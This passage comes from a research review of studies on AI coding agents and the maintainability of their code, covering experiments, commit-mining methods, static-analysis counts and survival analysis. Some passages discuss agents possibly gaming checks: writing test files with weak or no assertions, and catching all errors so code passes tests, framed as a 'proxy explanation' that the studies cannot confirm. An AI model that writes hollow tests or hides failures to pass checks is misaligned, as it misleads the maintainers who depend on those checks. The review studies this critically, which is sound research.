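Clean-up roughly doubled the cost of building the package, and the change request afterwards was no cheaper on the whole. The request's cost fell only for GPT-6.1 Sol, by less than one credit, after an extra 131 credits of clean-up. At that rate it would take about 150 similar requests to recover the expense, and a difference that small could easily be noise. The cost figures leave out runs with incomplete billing. Very few functions were above the threshold before the clean-up, so it could not have reduced later costs by much.

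The longer sessions help show whether agents neglect structure because they run out of time. Agents had 45 minutes per feature instead of 30, and twice the credits, but used almost none of the extra. Sonnet spent a little over seven minutes on all ten features in both cases and left the same number of warnings. It could remove most of them, but did so only when given a session for that purpose. Like the result of the anti-slop prompt, this supports the instruction explanation for the untidiness that static analysis can detect.

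Gemini's failures on the change request involved a flaw that the structural scores did not detect. The specification said that outside contractors could read some data but must never write any. In many runs, the agent's code enforced this by blocking the writing functions that existed at the time. The change request added new writing functions, and the contractors' view did not block them. This is technical debt, since the code passed every test until it had to be extended. Even after clean-up had left no overly complex functions, no duplication and no style warnings, Gemini completed the request in only 8 of 21 runs.

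Gemini did better in the runs with read-only reviews, completing 16 of 21, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin did not trace which review comments made the difference. If the result holds up, Gemini was able to write the safer version, and a review without specific structural targets helped it more than a clean-up aimed at such targets.

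### Whether permanent tests and rollback explain the stability

All 315 runs had two protections that the other experiments lacked: the system undid any feature attempt that failed, and later sessions could not normally edit a test file once the system had accepted it. An agent might therefore have broken things often without leaving any regressions to count. In SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI, by contrast, every change carried over to the next step.

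Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin consider this a plausible explanation for the stability, but they did no runs without the protection. The models were also newer than those in SWE-CI, and the task was a single small package with clear specifications. Runs with longer sessions averaged 97% on the hidden tests, so clean-up could have added at most three percentage points. The researchers had set ten points as the smallest gain worth having. An older and larger codebase with patchy tests might deteriorate under the same rules.

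The protection also made a later feature harder to add. In many of GPT-6.1 Sol's runs, an earlier session had written a test requiring the restricted view to reject any function that was not on a fixed list. This design was safer than Gemini's because it would keep new writing functions blocked. But the ninth feature, a priority ranking, needed a new function in that view. Adding one made the old test fail, and the agent could not edit the test. In 16 of the 21 runs with normal feature sessions and no follow-up, the ranking was never added. A maintainer with permission to change the test could have added the new function to the list.

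## Repository studies of what agents' changes add

In the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and wrote the prompts. Public repositories contain code that agents wrote for people who wanted to use it, and they hold far more of it than any experiment could produce. But nobody assigned that work at random, and researchers must first identify which code came from an agent.

### Finding the agents' commits

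*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that agents often leave. A trace can be an instruction file for the agent (such as `CLAUDE.md`), a line in the commit message naming the agent as co-author, a branch name that starts with `codex/`, or a bot account. Any of these can be missing. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but users can switch this off, and some instruction files contain an instruction never to sign. More than 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent had no trace in their commits.

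In these studies, a "human" commit is usually one in which nobody found a trace of an agent. Many of the studies rely on the AIDev dataset, and *AgenTag* (2026) reports that at least 5% of the pull requests AIDev labels as human disclose an agent's help. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, 27,842 of the agents' pull requests did not disclose an agent and 10,779 did. Unmarked agent code in the human group tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

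Agent commits are hard to identify from their content alone. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed the signatures from 7.8 million commits and trained classifiers to tell which ones came from agents. Only about a third of the commits flagged by the best classifier were actually from agents. Most of the useful clues came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's messages were typically 73 words long, compared with 10 for human ones. The code change by itself was a fairly weak clue.

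The choice of trace also affects which agents a study covers and what work they appear to do. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), a search for Claude Code's bot account found only 3.3% of the 850,157 commits that a combination of methods found. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev, compared with 5,137 for Claude Code, but left traces in only 843 commits. For Devin, an agent that appears in both kinds of data, new features made up 45% of classified pull requests but 21% of classified commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Two studies of the same agent could therefore reach different conclusions about its code just because they sampled different kinds of work.

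### Static analysis before and after each commit

Liu and colleagues identified agents' commits by explicit traces like these. They then compared the warnings from before and after each commit, where the difficult part was recognising old warnings that had moved. Suppose a file has an unused import on line 3 and a handler that catches every error on line 40. An agent adds two lines near the top, starts using the import, and refers to an undefined variable on line 60. The warning about the handler now appears on line 42. The method treats it as the old warning because the rule and message are the same and the line is close by. It counts the disappearance of the unused-import warning as a fix and the undefined variable as a new issue.

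The second version of their paper covers 302,579 commits by five assistants in 6,299 repositories. These commits introduced 484,366 issues:

| Type of issue | Number added | Share of all issues | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

The most common problem, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches errors too broadly. In the web archiving program ArchiveBox, for instance, Claude Code wrote a handler that caught every error and did nothing, which would have hidden any failure to load a file's metadata. Someone fixed it within hours. A different bug, in the web page collection tool Firecrawl, remained for 42 days after Devin wrote code that passed along a variable that didn't exist.

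The correctness issues are concentrated in few commits, averaging more than 17 per affected commit. Undefined names account for 82% of the issues. One missing import can trigger a warning everywhere the program uses the name, so the number of separate mistakes is probably much smaller than 28,931.

People quote the number of added issues more often than the number removed. The same commits removed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they added. But they added more correctness issues than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

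The small net reduction in smells could come from how they were counted. A new warning counts only if it is on a line the commit changed, while a warning that disappears counts as a fix wherever it was. For example, if an agent deletes the last use of an import, the new warning is on a line the agent didn't touch, so it isn't counted. But adding the first use of an unused import counts as a fix. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues left out commits that only deleted code, which would also have removed smells. The net reduction is under 2% of the smells added, so either choice could have determined whether agents appeared to add or remove smells overall.

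### How far to trust these numbers

Two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported issues by hand and judged 85.9% to be real. They also confirmed all 99 of the agent attributions they could check, but they used the same kind of metadata as the program, so they could not have detected a signed commit that a person had mostly written.

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%), so many issues seem to disappear early or not at all. An issue counted as gone even if someone deleted or rewrote the file for unrelated reasons. In the manual check, the program was right 84.8% of the time about whether an issue had survived.

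The share of commits that added an issue is unclear. The paper reports 9.1% overall (27,677 of 302,579 commits), but its rates for individual assistants range from 17.4% for Copilot to 29.1% for Gemini. The overall rate can't be lower than every assistant's rate if both are calculated from the same commits. The rates for individual assistants presumably leave out many commits, but the paper doesn't explain which ones.

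The study's biggest limitation is that it has no human baseline. Liu and colleagues did not include one because developers may use AI without leaving a trace, which would make any "human" group unreliable. Their reason is sound, but without a comparison the study can't show whether people would have left fewer issues in the same places.

### Comparisons with human pull requests

Studies that compare agents with people disagree. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the lines added by pull requests for signs of security weaknesses, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a human one, so there were many more lines in which a match could occur. The human pull requests all came from repositories that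 agents also used, but only 29% of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories, so differences between projects may have affected the result.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) examined 182 repositories and found the opposite, that agents' contributions introduced more security weaknesses than human ones. The two studies used different projects and different ways of detecting weaknesses, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

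The largest comparison is Joshi's 2026 master's thesis at TU Delft, *Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability*. Joshi collected 4.4 million agent pull requests and 518,000 human ones, and compared 321,986 of them in detail. Agents refactored less often than people and in fewer ways, but when they did, they tended to change larger regions of code. Code that agents had modified was more likely to contain smells after the merge, but typical changes in other maintainability scores were broadly similar for agents and people.

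If agents refactor less, technical debt can build up even when each new change is as clean as a person's. Agents may refactor less because people ask them for specific fixes and do the refactoring themselves. The result on smells is harder to interpret because smells found after a merge may predate the agent's change.

The size of a change strongly affects all these counts. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube before and after 1,210 bug fixes by five agents. Some agents seemed to introduce many more issues than others, but the differences largely disappeared once the researchers divided the issue counts by lines changed.

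### Projects before and after they adopt an agent

Other researchers follow whole projects, so they don't have to attribute each line. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor instruction file and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that never added such a file. They matched projects on programming language and past activity, including month-by-month changes over the previous six months.

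The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose warnings in an adopting project rise from 100 to 143 while warnings in similar projects rise by 10%. Without Cursor, the project would be expected to reach 110, so the estimated effect is 143 ÷ 110 = 1.3, a 30% increase. He et al. used a more elaborate version, which predicts each adopter's later months without Cursor from data on projects that had not yet adopted it.

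The calculation assumes that the projects that adopted Cursor would otherwise have developed like the comparison projects. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups followed similar paths before adoption. A sudden change of plan could still bias the result. If a team adopts Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, the calculation would attribute to Cursor code and complexity that the feature would have added anyway.

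Projects added several times as many lines as expected in their first month with Cursor. The gain in speed was gone after two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted. Both increases were larger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files wrote at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

Cursor was partly a conventional editor steered by a person during this period, and its agent mode became the default only in February 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied similar methods to agents that submit their own pull requests. It separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor from 117 that had used one. The table shows average changes after adoption, with an asterisk marking estimates that are not statistically significant.

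| | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Complexity rose in all three groups, even where agents brought no lasting gain in speed. The evidence is weakest for the group in the last column, which had only 73 comparison projects. Its complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused that part of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning but don't think there are enough of them to invalidate the comparison.

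### More code and worse code

Cognitive complexity is SonarQube's score for how hard code is to follow, and these studies add it up over the whole project. If a project doubles in size and the new code is as simple as the old, its score doubles too. The 42% rise could therefore mean that the code became harder to follow, that there was more of it, or both.

When He and colleagues accounted for the size of the codebase in further models, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. Most of the increase in both therefore came with growth in the codebase. They regard the remaining 9% as strong evidence that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex. It is the best evidence from repositories that the code itself got worse, but a harder mix of tasks could also produce a difference of that size.

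Dividing by size can mislead in the other direction. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared architectural smells, such as groups of packages that all depend on one another, in 74 Java projects that had adopted agents and 77 that had not. The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but the total number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82) while the code grew by 12.8%. An agent that padded its code with harmless lines would get the same apparent improvement.

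Extra code gives maintainers more to read and test, but it isn't technical debt if it does something people need. None of these studies measured how much useful functionality the added lines provided. Across all their projects, with or without Cursor, He and colleagues found that a rise in complexity or warnings led to fewer added lines the following month. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the interest on technical debt, although adding fewer lines doesn't always mean slower progress. They calculate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel out Cursor's gain in speed. The actual rise was far smaller, so they suspect that many developers also got frustrated and stopped using the tool.

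Written guidance may limit the rise in complexity. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the projects from the study of autonomous agents, comparing those that had instructions or settings for AI tools saved in the repository with those that did not. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 27% in those with such files and 53% in those without. The instruction explanation predicts a difference in this direction. But teams that write down their coding standards may also review code more carefully or use better models, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis to test.

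### Duplicated code

None of the three groups in the table shows a clear rise in duplication, whereas duplicated code nearly doubled in the programs that agents extended in SlopCodeBench. SonarQube's definition of duplication may explain some of the difference. It usually counts code as duplicated only if at least ten statements or 100 tokens in a row are repeated, so it would miss the two lines of tax code that the online shop's agent copied into other functions.

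The code-analytics company GitClear has reported rising duplication and rework in the repositories it analyses, and people often cite its reports as evidence against AI-written code. As Robbes and colleagues point out, GitClear compared code from before and after Copilot's arrival without identifying which code involved AI. Much else about programming changed over the same period, so the increases may have other causes. Copilot also began as a tool for completing code as a programmer types, so even a real effect of AI in the earlier data would be weak evidence about agents.

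### Tests that check nothing

A project's tests protect its maintainers only if they fail when the code is wrong. Both of these tests run the shop's refund function, but only the second would notice a missing tax:

```python
def test_refund_runs():
    refund_total(items)

def test_refund_includes_tax():
    assert refund_total(items) == 24
```

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined changes to 86,156 test files in 33,596 pull requests by five agents. They searched the added lines for strong checks, such as comparing a result with an expected value or testing for a particular error, and weak ones, such as confirming that a result exists. In 80.2% of cases, the agent added only weak checks or none.

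That figure overstates the problem. If an agent updates a function's name in an existing test, it adds no new check, but the test may be as strong as before. The classification also treats any simple true-or-false check as weak, including useful ones such as confirming that an item is exempt from tax. New test files are a fairer measure because the agent wrote everything in them. Strong checks appeared in 18% of Codex's new test files and 67% of Claude Code's, so even Claude Code left about a third without one.

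Banik and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents more for producing plausible test files than for working out what the correct result should be. This would be a clear case of the proxy explanation, since a reviewer who sees a new test file may assume that it tests something. But the study has no data on training, and weak checks could also reflect a lack of skill, because writing a strong check requires knowing the right answer. The type of task made only a modest difference. Agents added strong checks in 18.2% of cases when building features and in only 24.9% when the task was mainly about tests.

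The study has no human baseline either, and people also write tests that check very little. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares pull requests written with agents to human ones, using test smells, which are patterns that make tests less reliable or harder to maintain. The agent pull requests added fewer smells than the human ones when they introduced tests, and more when they modified existing tests. For individual test methods, there was no significant overall difference.

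### Why smell counts can't reveal a motive

The ArchiveBox handler that caught every error and did nothing fits the proxy explanation, since a program that ignores its errors is less likely to fail a test. But the agent might also not have known which errors could occur, or might have copied the style of the surrounding code, or the user might have asked for a program that never crashes. The static analysis warning would be the same in every case.

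Repositories seldom contain the evidence needed to decide between these possibilities. Robbes and colleagues note that the original prompt is usually missing, along with any record of how closely a developer supervised the work. Without the prompt, researchers can't tell whether the user asked for maintainable code. A commit also doesn't show which tests the agent could see, or whether it considered a better solution and rejected it.

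Liu and colleagues found that agents removed more code smells than they added but made security worse, and even this contrast has at least two explanations. Many projects run a style checker automatically on every change, and an agent that worked only on what was checked would fix those warnings and neglect security. Liu and colleagues prefer the explanation that agents are more capable of fixing smells, which follow simple patterns, than security problems, which require understanding how the whole program works. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it did not record which checks each project ran when the agent made its changes.

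## Repository studies of what happens to code after merge

Static analysis warnings describe code at the time it is committed. Other researchers have followed merged lines through a project's later history and recorded who changed each line, when and why. If agents' code were harder to maintain, one might expect people to rewrite it sooner or fix more bugs in it. Studies have reached conflicting results on both points, and much of the conflict comes from differences in measurement.

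### Following five lines of code

Survival analysis is a family of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, such as a patient's relapse after treatment. For code, this is the time from when a line enters the project's main branch to when a later commit changes or deletes it. Suppose an agent adds four lines to the online shop's code 150 days before a study ends, and a fifth 50 days before the end.

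| Line | What happens | What the study records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A programmer changes the tax rate in it after 10 days | Changed on day 10 |
| 2 | A programmer deletes it after 40 days | Changed on day 40 |
| 3 | An automatic formatter adds a space to it after 60 days | Changed on day 60 |
| 4 | Someone inserts code above it, which moves it down the file | Unchanged for at least 150 days |
| 5 | Nothing | Unchanged for at least 50 days |

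Nobody knows how long lines 4 and 5 will eventually last. Statisticians call such lines censored. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, counts a censored line for as long as the study could watch it and then drops it. Whenever a line changes, the method multiplies the estimated share of unchanged lines by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of lines that change at that moment and n is the number still unchanged and under observation just before. Here n is 5 on day 10 and 4 on day 40. By day 60 it is only 2, because line 5 has dropped out. The estimated share of lines that last beyond day 60 is therefore

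(1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/2) = 0.3

Leaving line 5 out from the start would give 25%, and assuming that it stayed unchanged would give 40%.

A hazard ratio compares how likely agent and human lines are to change at any given moment, counting only lines that haven't changed yet. If 10 in every 1,000 such human lines change in a particular week, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that 15 in every 1,000 agent lines do, and a ratio of 0.8 means that 8 do. When the ratio stays constant over time, the shares still unchanged are related by

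agent share = (human share)^(hazard ratio)

If 70% of human lines are unchanged after five months, a hazard ratio of 1.5 leaves about 59% of agent lines unchanged and a ratio of 0.8 leaves about 75%. If the 95% interval around the ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between agent and human lines. Researchers usually estimate the ratio with Cox regression, which can compare agent lines only with human lines in the same repository. This matters because some projects rewrite their code much more often than others.

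### Why a long life is ambiguous

Code can last because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it. If the shop's programmer updates two copies of the tax rule but misses the one in `refund_total`, the missed copy is wrong but survives unchanged, so it looks the most durable by this measure.

Short-lived code is just as hard to interpret, since people keep changing the busiest parts of a product to add features. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tried to predict which of the files that agents had worked on would change again. A simple model using only a file's size and its recent changes ranked a file that later changed above one that didn't 78% of the time. Models using the words in the code did so about 70% of the time. How long code lasts therefore depends a good deal on where it is in the codebase, regardless of who wrote it.

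Researchers usually sort changes by purpose into corrective (fixing faults), adaptive (fitting the software to new requirements or surroundings), perfective (improving what exists) and preventive (heading off future problems). A high rate of corrective changes is closer to evidence of poor code than a high rate of changes in general.

### Similar turnover, more bug fixes

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller tracked every line that 182 open-source projects merged between May 2025 and May 2026. They identified agents by the names and signatures in commits, compared lines within the same repository, and adjusted for the kind of file.

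Overall, agent lines were about as likely to change as human ones (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), though the ratio varied widely between projects. For corrective changes, the hazard ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12), mostly because of bug fixes. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agent lines were about half as likely to change for reasons of style or formatting, which helps explain why the overall rates were similar.

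The lower end of the interval for corrective maintenance is close to 1, and Xia and Miller tested 18 categories and subcategories of maintenance, so the result is suggestive rather than firm. They also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were 8% higher. If 20% of a project's commits were corrective, that increase would bring the figure to about 21.3%. The odds rose by a similar amount for commits by people. However, the paper lists no adjustment for the calendar month, so anything else that rose with agents' share over the year could have contributed.

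Projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review also had relatively more changes to their agent code. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. This result covers all changes, not just fixes. Together, the six project characteristics that the researchers examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

### Four other designs

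Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that people's commits were slightly more likely than any agent's to keep all the lines they added. They sampled 1,560 commits by people and 1,560 by each of five agents, all from merged pull requests, and checked three days, one week and three weeks later whether the added lines were still there.

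This measure penalizes large contributions, because a single changed line counts as a failure. The median human pull request in the full dataset changed about 60 lines, and the median one by Claude Code changed 376. If every line had an independent 1% chance of changing, all the lines would survive in 55% of 60-line contributions but in only 2% of 376-line ones. Size can't explain the whole difference, since Codex's commits also survived intact less often than human ones, even though its pull requests were no larger. But Popescu and colleagues compared agents and people working in different repositories, and they measured survival from a pull request's first substantial commit, so edits made during review may have counted against the code.

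Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, summarise three more studies, each of which counted something different:

- Sawada and colleagues followed whole files. People made about 83% of the later changes to files that agents had created. The most common reason for changing those files was to extend features, whereas for human files it was to fix bugs.
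- Kraishan counted later commits to the file that a pull request had changed most, over 90 days, and divided by the size of the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest rate. Copilot and Cursor were also below the human level, and Codex and Devin were close to it.
- Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a later pull request that edited the same file within 30 days and that they could verify was a fix. Across 218 repositories, agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing one, and the same agent made 69.6% of those fixes.

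Sawada and colleagues' result on bug fixes is the opposite of Xia and Miller's. Kraishan's ranking may be partly due to dividing the number of later commits by pull request size. Claude Code's typical pull request was much longer than a human one, so the same number of later commits would give it a much lower rate.

### A first answer that depended on weighting

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tested the worry that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon rewrite it. They followed the lines from 2,802 pull requests that 215 repositories had merged by August 2025, and recorded changes until the end of that year. Agent lines changed later than human lines in the same repositories, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93).

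That figure gives each pull request the same weight. With equal weight for each line, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference. Rahman and colleagues use a hypothetical repository to show why the weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests. Both figures are correct, but the line-based one mostly describes a single unusual contribution.

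Agent and human lines changed at the same rate in the first two weeks, and the gap was widest after 90 days. The gap remained when the researchers compared code within the same repository and type of task, so agents' different mix of fixes and features doesn't explain it. But maintainers had merged the supervised agents' code later in the year than the human code. When the researchers also compared only code from the same month, the estimate for those agents was close to 1 and too imprecise to show whether their code differed from human code.

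### The same lines under 88 specifications

The November 2026 study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, starts from the same 854,139 lines. Rahman and colleagues varied nine choices that such a study has to make:

1. how to follow a line through later commits
2. which files to leave out
3. whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
4. what counts as a change
5. how to infer a change's purpose
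6. whether to compare code across all repositories or only within each one
7. how to compute the uncertainty
8. how long to follow the code
9. how to identify who made each change

The choices that affect the hazard ratio combine into 88 specifications. Half cover Devin, to which developers delegate whole tasks, and the other half cover Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees.

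Line 4 in the example moved without changing, but a tracker that uses only line numbers would record it as changed. When a researcher checked about 300 lines by hand, only 36% of the changes reported by that kind of tracker were real, compared with 99% for a tracker that followed each line as it moved.

The main analysis also excludes copies of other people's libraries and files that a program generates, which reduces the total to 644,177 lines. Projects often store such files, and updating one can change thousands of lines at once. Human pull requests had added 96% of the lines that the earlier study identified as such code. Including this code made people's code appear to change nearly twice as often (46.5% of lines instead of 25.0%).

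The table shows hazard ratios from comparisons across all repositories. The intervals account for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together.

| What the researchers counted | Supervised agents | Devin | Devin, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line once | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request once | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of added lines once | 0.83 | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
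| Each line once, with copied and generated files | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| Each line once, without Devin's largest pull request | – | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each line once, pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | – | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

Devin's estimate moves from one side of 1 to the other largely because of a single pull request, which added 36,537 lines to pdfme, a tool for making PDF files. Those lines make up 42% of Devin's total in the study, and fewer than 5% of them changed. Any choice that reduces the weight of that pull request makes Devin's code look less durable. The eight-month requirement has this effect because it excludes that pull request, along with 141 others. The longer follow-up itself made almost no difference.

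### How the treatment of uncertainty changes the verdict on Devin

Suppose a formatter changes 1,000 of Devin's lines in one commit. That is one decision in one project, but a calculation that treats lines as independent counts it as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. In this dataset, that assumption makes the intervals about 50 times too narrow. Devin's interval in the first row of the table would shrink to 0.88–0.91, and its code would seem clearly more durable than human code.

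The next table counts the verdicts under both methods. Each cell gives three numbers: the counts of specifications in which agent code lasted longer, showed no significant difference, and changed sooner, in that order.

| Comparison | Allowing for shared repositories | Treating lines as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across repositories | 13 / 9 / 0 | 21 / 0 / 1 |
| Supervised agents, within repositories | 11 / 10 / 1 | 21 / 0 / 1 |
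| Devin, across repositories | 1 / 18 / 3 | 5 / 2 / 15 |
| Devin, within repositories | 0 / 22 / 0 | 11 / 4 / 7 |

With so many specifications, some would reach significance by chance even if there were no real difference. Rahman and colleagues therefore shuffled the pull requests' authorship labels 500 times and repeated the whole analysis each time. The shuffled data rarely produced as many "longer" verdicts as the supervised agents had (p = 0.008, both across and within repositories). Devin's three "sooner" verdicts were no more than expected by chance.

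The supervised agents' result comes mainly from Copilot. Its lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95) against human lines in the same repositories, while the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. More of the supervised agents' code was in new files and test files, which people change less often, but adjusting for this didn't remove the difference. The remaining difference could reflect better code, closer review before the merge, or easier tasks.

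The 22 findings of no difference between Devin and human code within repositories are very weak evidence that the two are alike. Only 31 repositories had both, so the study could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

All this code also dates from before August 2025. Devin opened pull requests in only six of the 215 repositories in the first half of 2026, so the researchers couldn't simply extend the study to newer versions.

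### What counts as a bug fix

One commit in the study restyled 128 lines that Devin had written in the translation tool lingo.dev. Its message begins with "fix:" because the old style failed an automatic check. A rule that searches for the word "fix" labels this commit corrective, but two of the three language models that read it labelled it perfective.

Keyword rules can also misclassify commits by matching part of an unrelated word. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues found that a rule that searched for "auth" to identify security work also matched "Co-authored-by", the phrase agents use to sign their commits. With that error, preventive changes appeared to account for 29.7% of the commits that changed agent code, compared with 18.8% for human code. Matching only whole words reduced the shares to 3.9% and 3.5%.

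For the November study, researchers classified 5,303 commits with keyword rules and with three language models, then compared the results with 618 labels that a person had assigned. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The keyword rules scored 0.38 and the models 0.69 to 0.71. Two people who labelled the same commits scored 0.68, so the models matched the human labels about as well as a second person would.

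According to the keyword classifier, people and agents changed Devin's code for different reasons than they changed human code, but the language-model classifiers showed no such difference. After a correction for the language models' known errors, about 24% of the commits that changed code were corrective, whether supervised agents, Devin or people had written the code.

The human labels suggest a difference for the supervised agents, with 28% of changes corrective compared with 21% for human code. The models' labels show the same difference in those 618 commits, but their majority vote shows no sign of it in the thousands of other commits, so it may be a quirk of the sample.

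Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. The overall hazard ratio was 0.92, again with no significant difference. For corrective changes, it was 0.68 when the labels came mainly from keywords and 1.37 when they came from the language models, and neither result was statistically significant.

This doesn't refute Xia and Miller. The more accurate labels gave a ratio close to their 1.49, and their own classifier, which combined rules with a language model, scored 0.94 against a person's labels for 100 commits. Their data also include more recent code. The equal shares of corrective commits don't contradict their result either, because a hazard ratio for lines gives more weight to fixes that change many lines. Agent code may need more fixing, but the results of repository studies depend too much on method for us to be sure.

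### Who does the follow-up work

In the November study, people made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agent-written code. The share varied with the unit counted, the time limit and the rule for identifying authors, but people made most of the changes under every combination. Agents' largest share was 29.9%, for follow-up pull requests on Devin's code in the first week.

These numbers largely reconcile the seemingly contradictory results of Sawada and colleagues and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. When an agent changed agent-written code, it was nearly always the same agent that had written the code, but agents did a minority of the follow-up work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only verified fixes, and agents may well make a larger share of those than of follow-up work in general.

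Agents played a larger role in Xia and Miller's data, making nearly half of all the changes to agent lines and close to half of the bug fixes. In the November study, agents accounted for less than 10% of changed agent lines. Both studies counted lines here, so the unit can't explain the difference. Xia and Miller followed projects until May 2026 and selected those that used agents steadily. They counted a commit as an agent's if it carried an agent's signature, while the November study normally went by the account that made the commit. Nobody has worked out how much each of these differences contributes.

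### Which results survive a change of method

Rahman and colleagues ran approximate versions of all five published study designs on their own data. Sawada and colleagues' result held up best, with people making 88.2% of later changes to agents' files.

With Popescu and colleagues' design, Claude Code's and Devin's lines again survived the first three weeks less often than human lines, but Copilot's and Codex's survived more often, contrary to the original result. When code was compared within the same repository, only Copilot's differed significantly from human code, and it lasted longer. With Kraishan's design, Copilot's code received less follow-up work, as in the original, but the differences between agents and people disappeared after adjusting for the repository.

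The data don't show which follow-up pull requests were verified fixes, so they can't be used to test Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' result. The odds of a change of any kind within 30 days were 0.86 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones, which is not a significant difference. Agents' code could still need more fixes, as it did in Xia and Miller's data, even if it doesn't change more often overall.

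Two results are therefore well supported for code from 2025. Copilot's code tended to last at least as long as human code in the same projects, and people did most of the later work on agents' code. Comparisons of agents as a group with people in the same repositories found no clear difference in how soon their code changed, except when each pull request had equal weight. With that weighting, agents' code lasted longer. But all these studies cover only merged code, and maintainers reject agents' pull requests more often than human ones, so merged agent code has passed a stricter selection.

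### From follow-up fixes to cost

None of these studies recorded how long any of the later work took. A one-line fix counts the same whether it takes five minutes or two days. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, agents' merges needed 1.34 more fixes per 100 than human ones (3.68 against 2.34). If each fix took two hours, including review, the extra fixes would add about 2.7 hours per 100 merges, or about a minute and a half per merge. At ten hours per fix, they would add about eight minutes per merge. However, a single serious failure, such as one in a shop's payment system, could cost more than all the other fixes combined.

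Some follow-up work by agents continues the original job rather than repairing it. Devin typically returned to its own code within three days, and Copilot after about six weeks. Of 20 sampled returns by Devin, 14 belonged to the original job. Seven of those continued the same feature or fix, and seven were the next in a planned series of similar changes. Of 20 sampled returns by Copilot, six belonged to the original job. These samples are small, but they suggest that counting every quick follow-up as maintenance would include some unfinished or staged work.

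The number of fixes also depends on how hard people look for faults. A team that distrusts its agents may check their code more closely and so find more bugs.

Above all, a count of fixes misses most of the extra work that technical debt causes. When the shop's programmer edits the three copies of the tax rule to exempt children's clothing, her commit message describes a new tax rule, so a classifier will probably label the change adaptive maintenance. The repository doesn't record the time she spent looking for the copies. The duplication shows up as corrective maintenance only if she misses a copy and somebody notices the wrong refunds.

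## How a repository study could test for proxy goals

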